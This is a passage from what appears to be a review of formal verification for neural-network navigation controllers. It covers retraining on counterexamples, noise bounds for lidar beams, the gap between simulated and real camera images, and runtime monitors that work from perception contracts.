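Counterexamples can help improve a policy even without this test. According to *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Habeeb and colleagues collect unsafe runs of camera-based systems and use them to help retrain the controller. This approach needs only real violations, which are easier to confirm than false alarms.

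The gap between the sensor model and the real sensor is probably easiest to close for lidar. If each beam can be wrong by up to 2 centimetres, the verifier can add one bounded variable per beam to its queries. The proof then covers this noise but still depends on the map. Another option is to use the distance readings as the state, as Jain and colleagues did for the Turtlebot. The existing method may therefore work for a robot with a few distance readings.

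No comparable bound exists for camera images. Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on simulated runway images, used it to verify a network, and measured how closely the generated images match the simulated ones. This measurement doesn't show how closely the simulated images match a real runway. Hsieh and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Li, Yang and colleagues also used simulated images to measure perception errors. Li, Yang and colleagues say they plan to test their method on real hardware.

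Li, Yang and colleagues also suggest using the contract during flight to detect imminent safety violations. The contract defines which estimates are acceptable for a given true position, but an aircraft that relies on its camera doesn't know its true position. A monitor would have to work backwards from each estimate to all the positions that the contract allows, then check whether any of them is unsafe. They describe computing this set of positions as the main difficulty. If the camera's error exceeds what the contract allows, the true position may lie outside the set, and the monitor could miss the danger.
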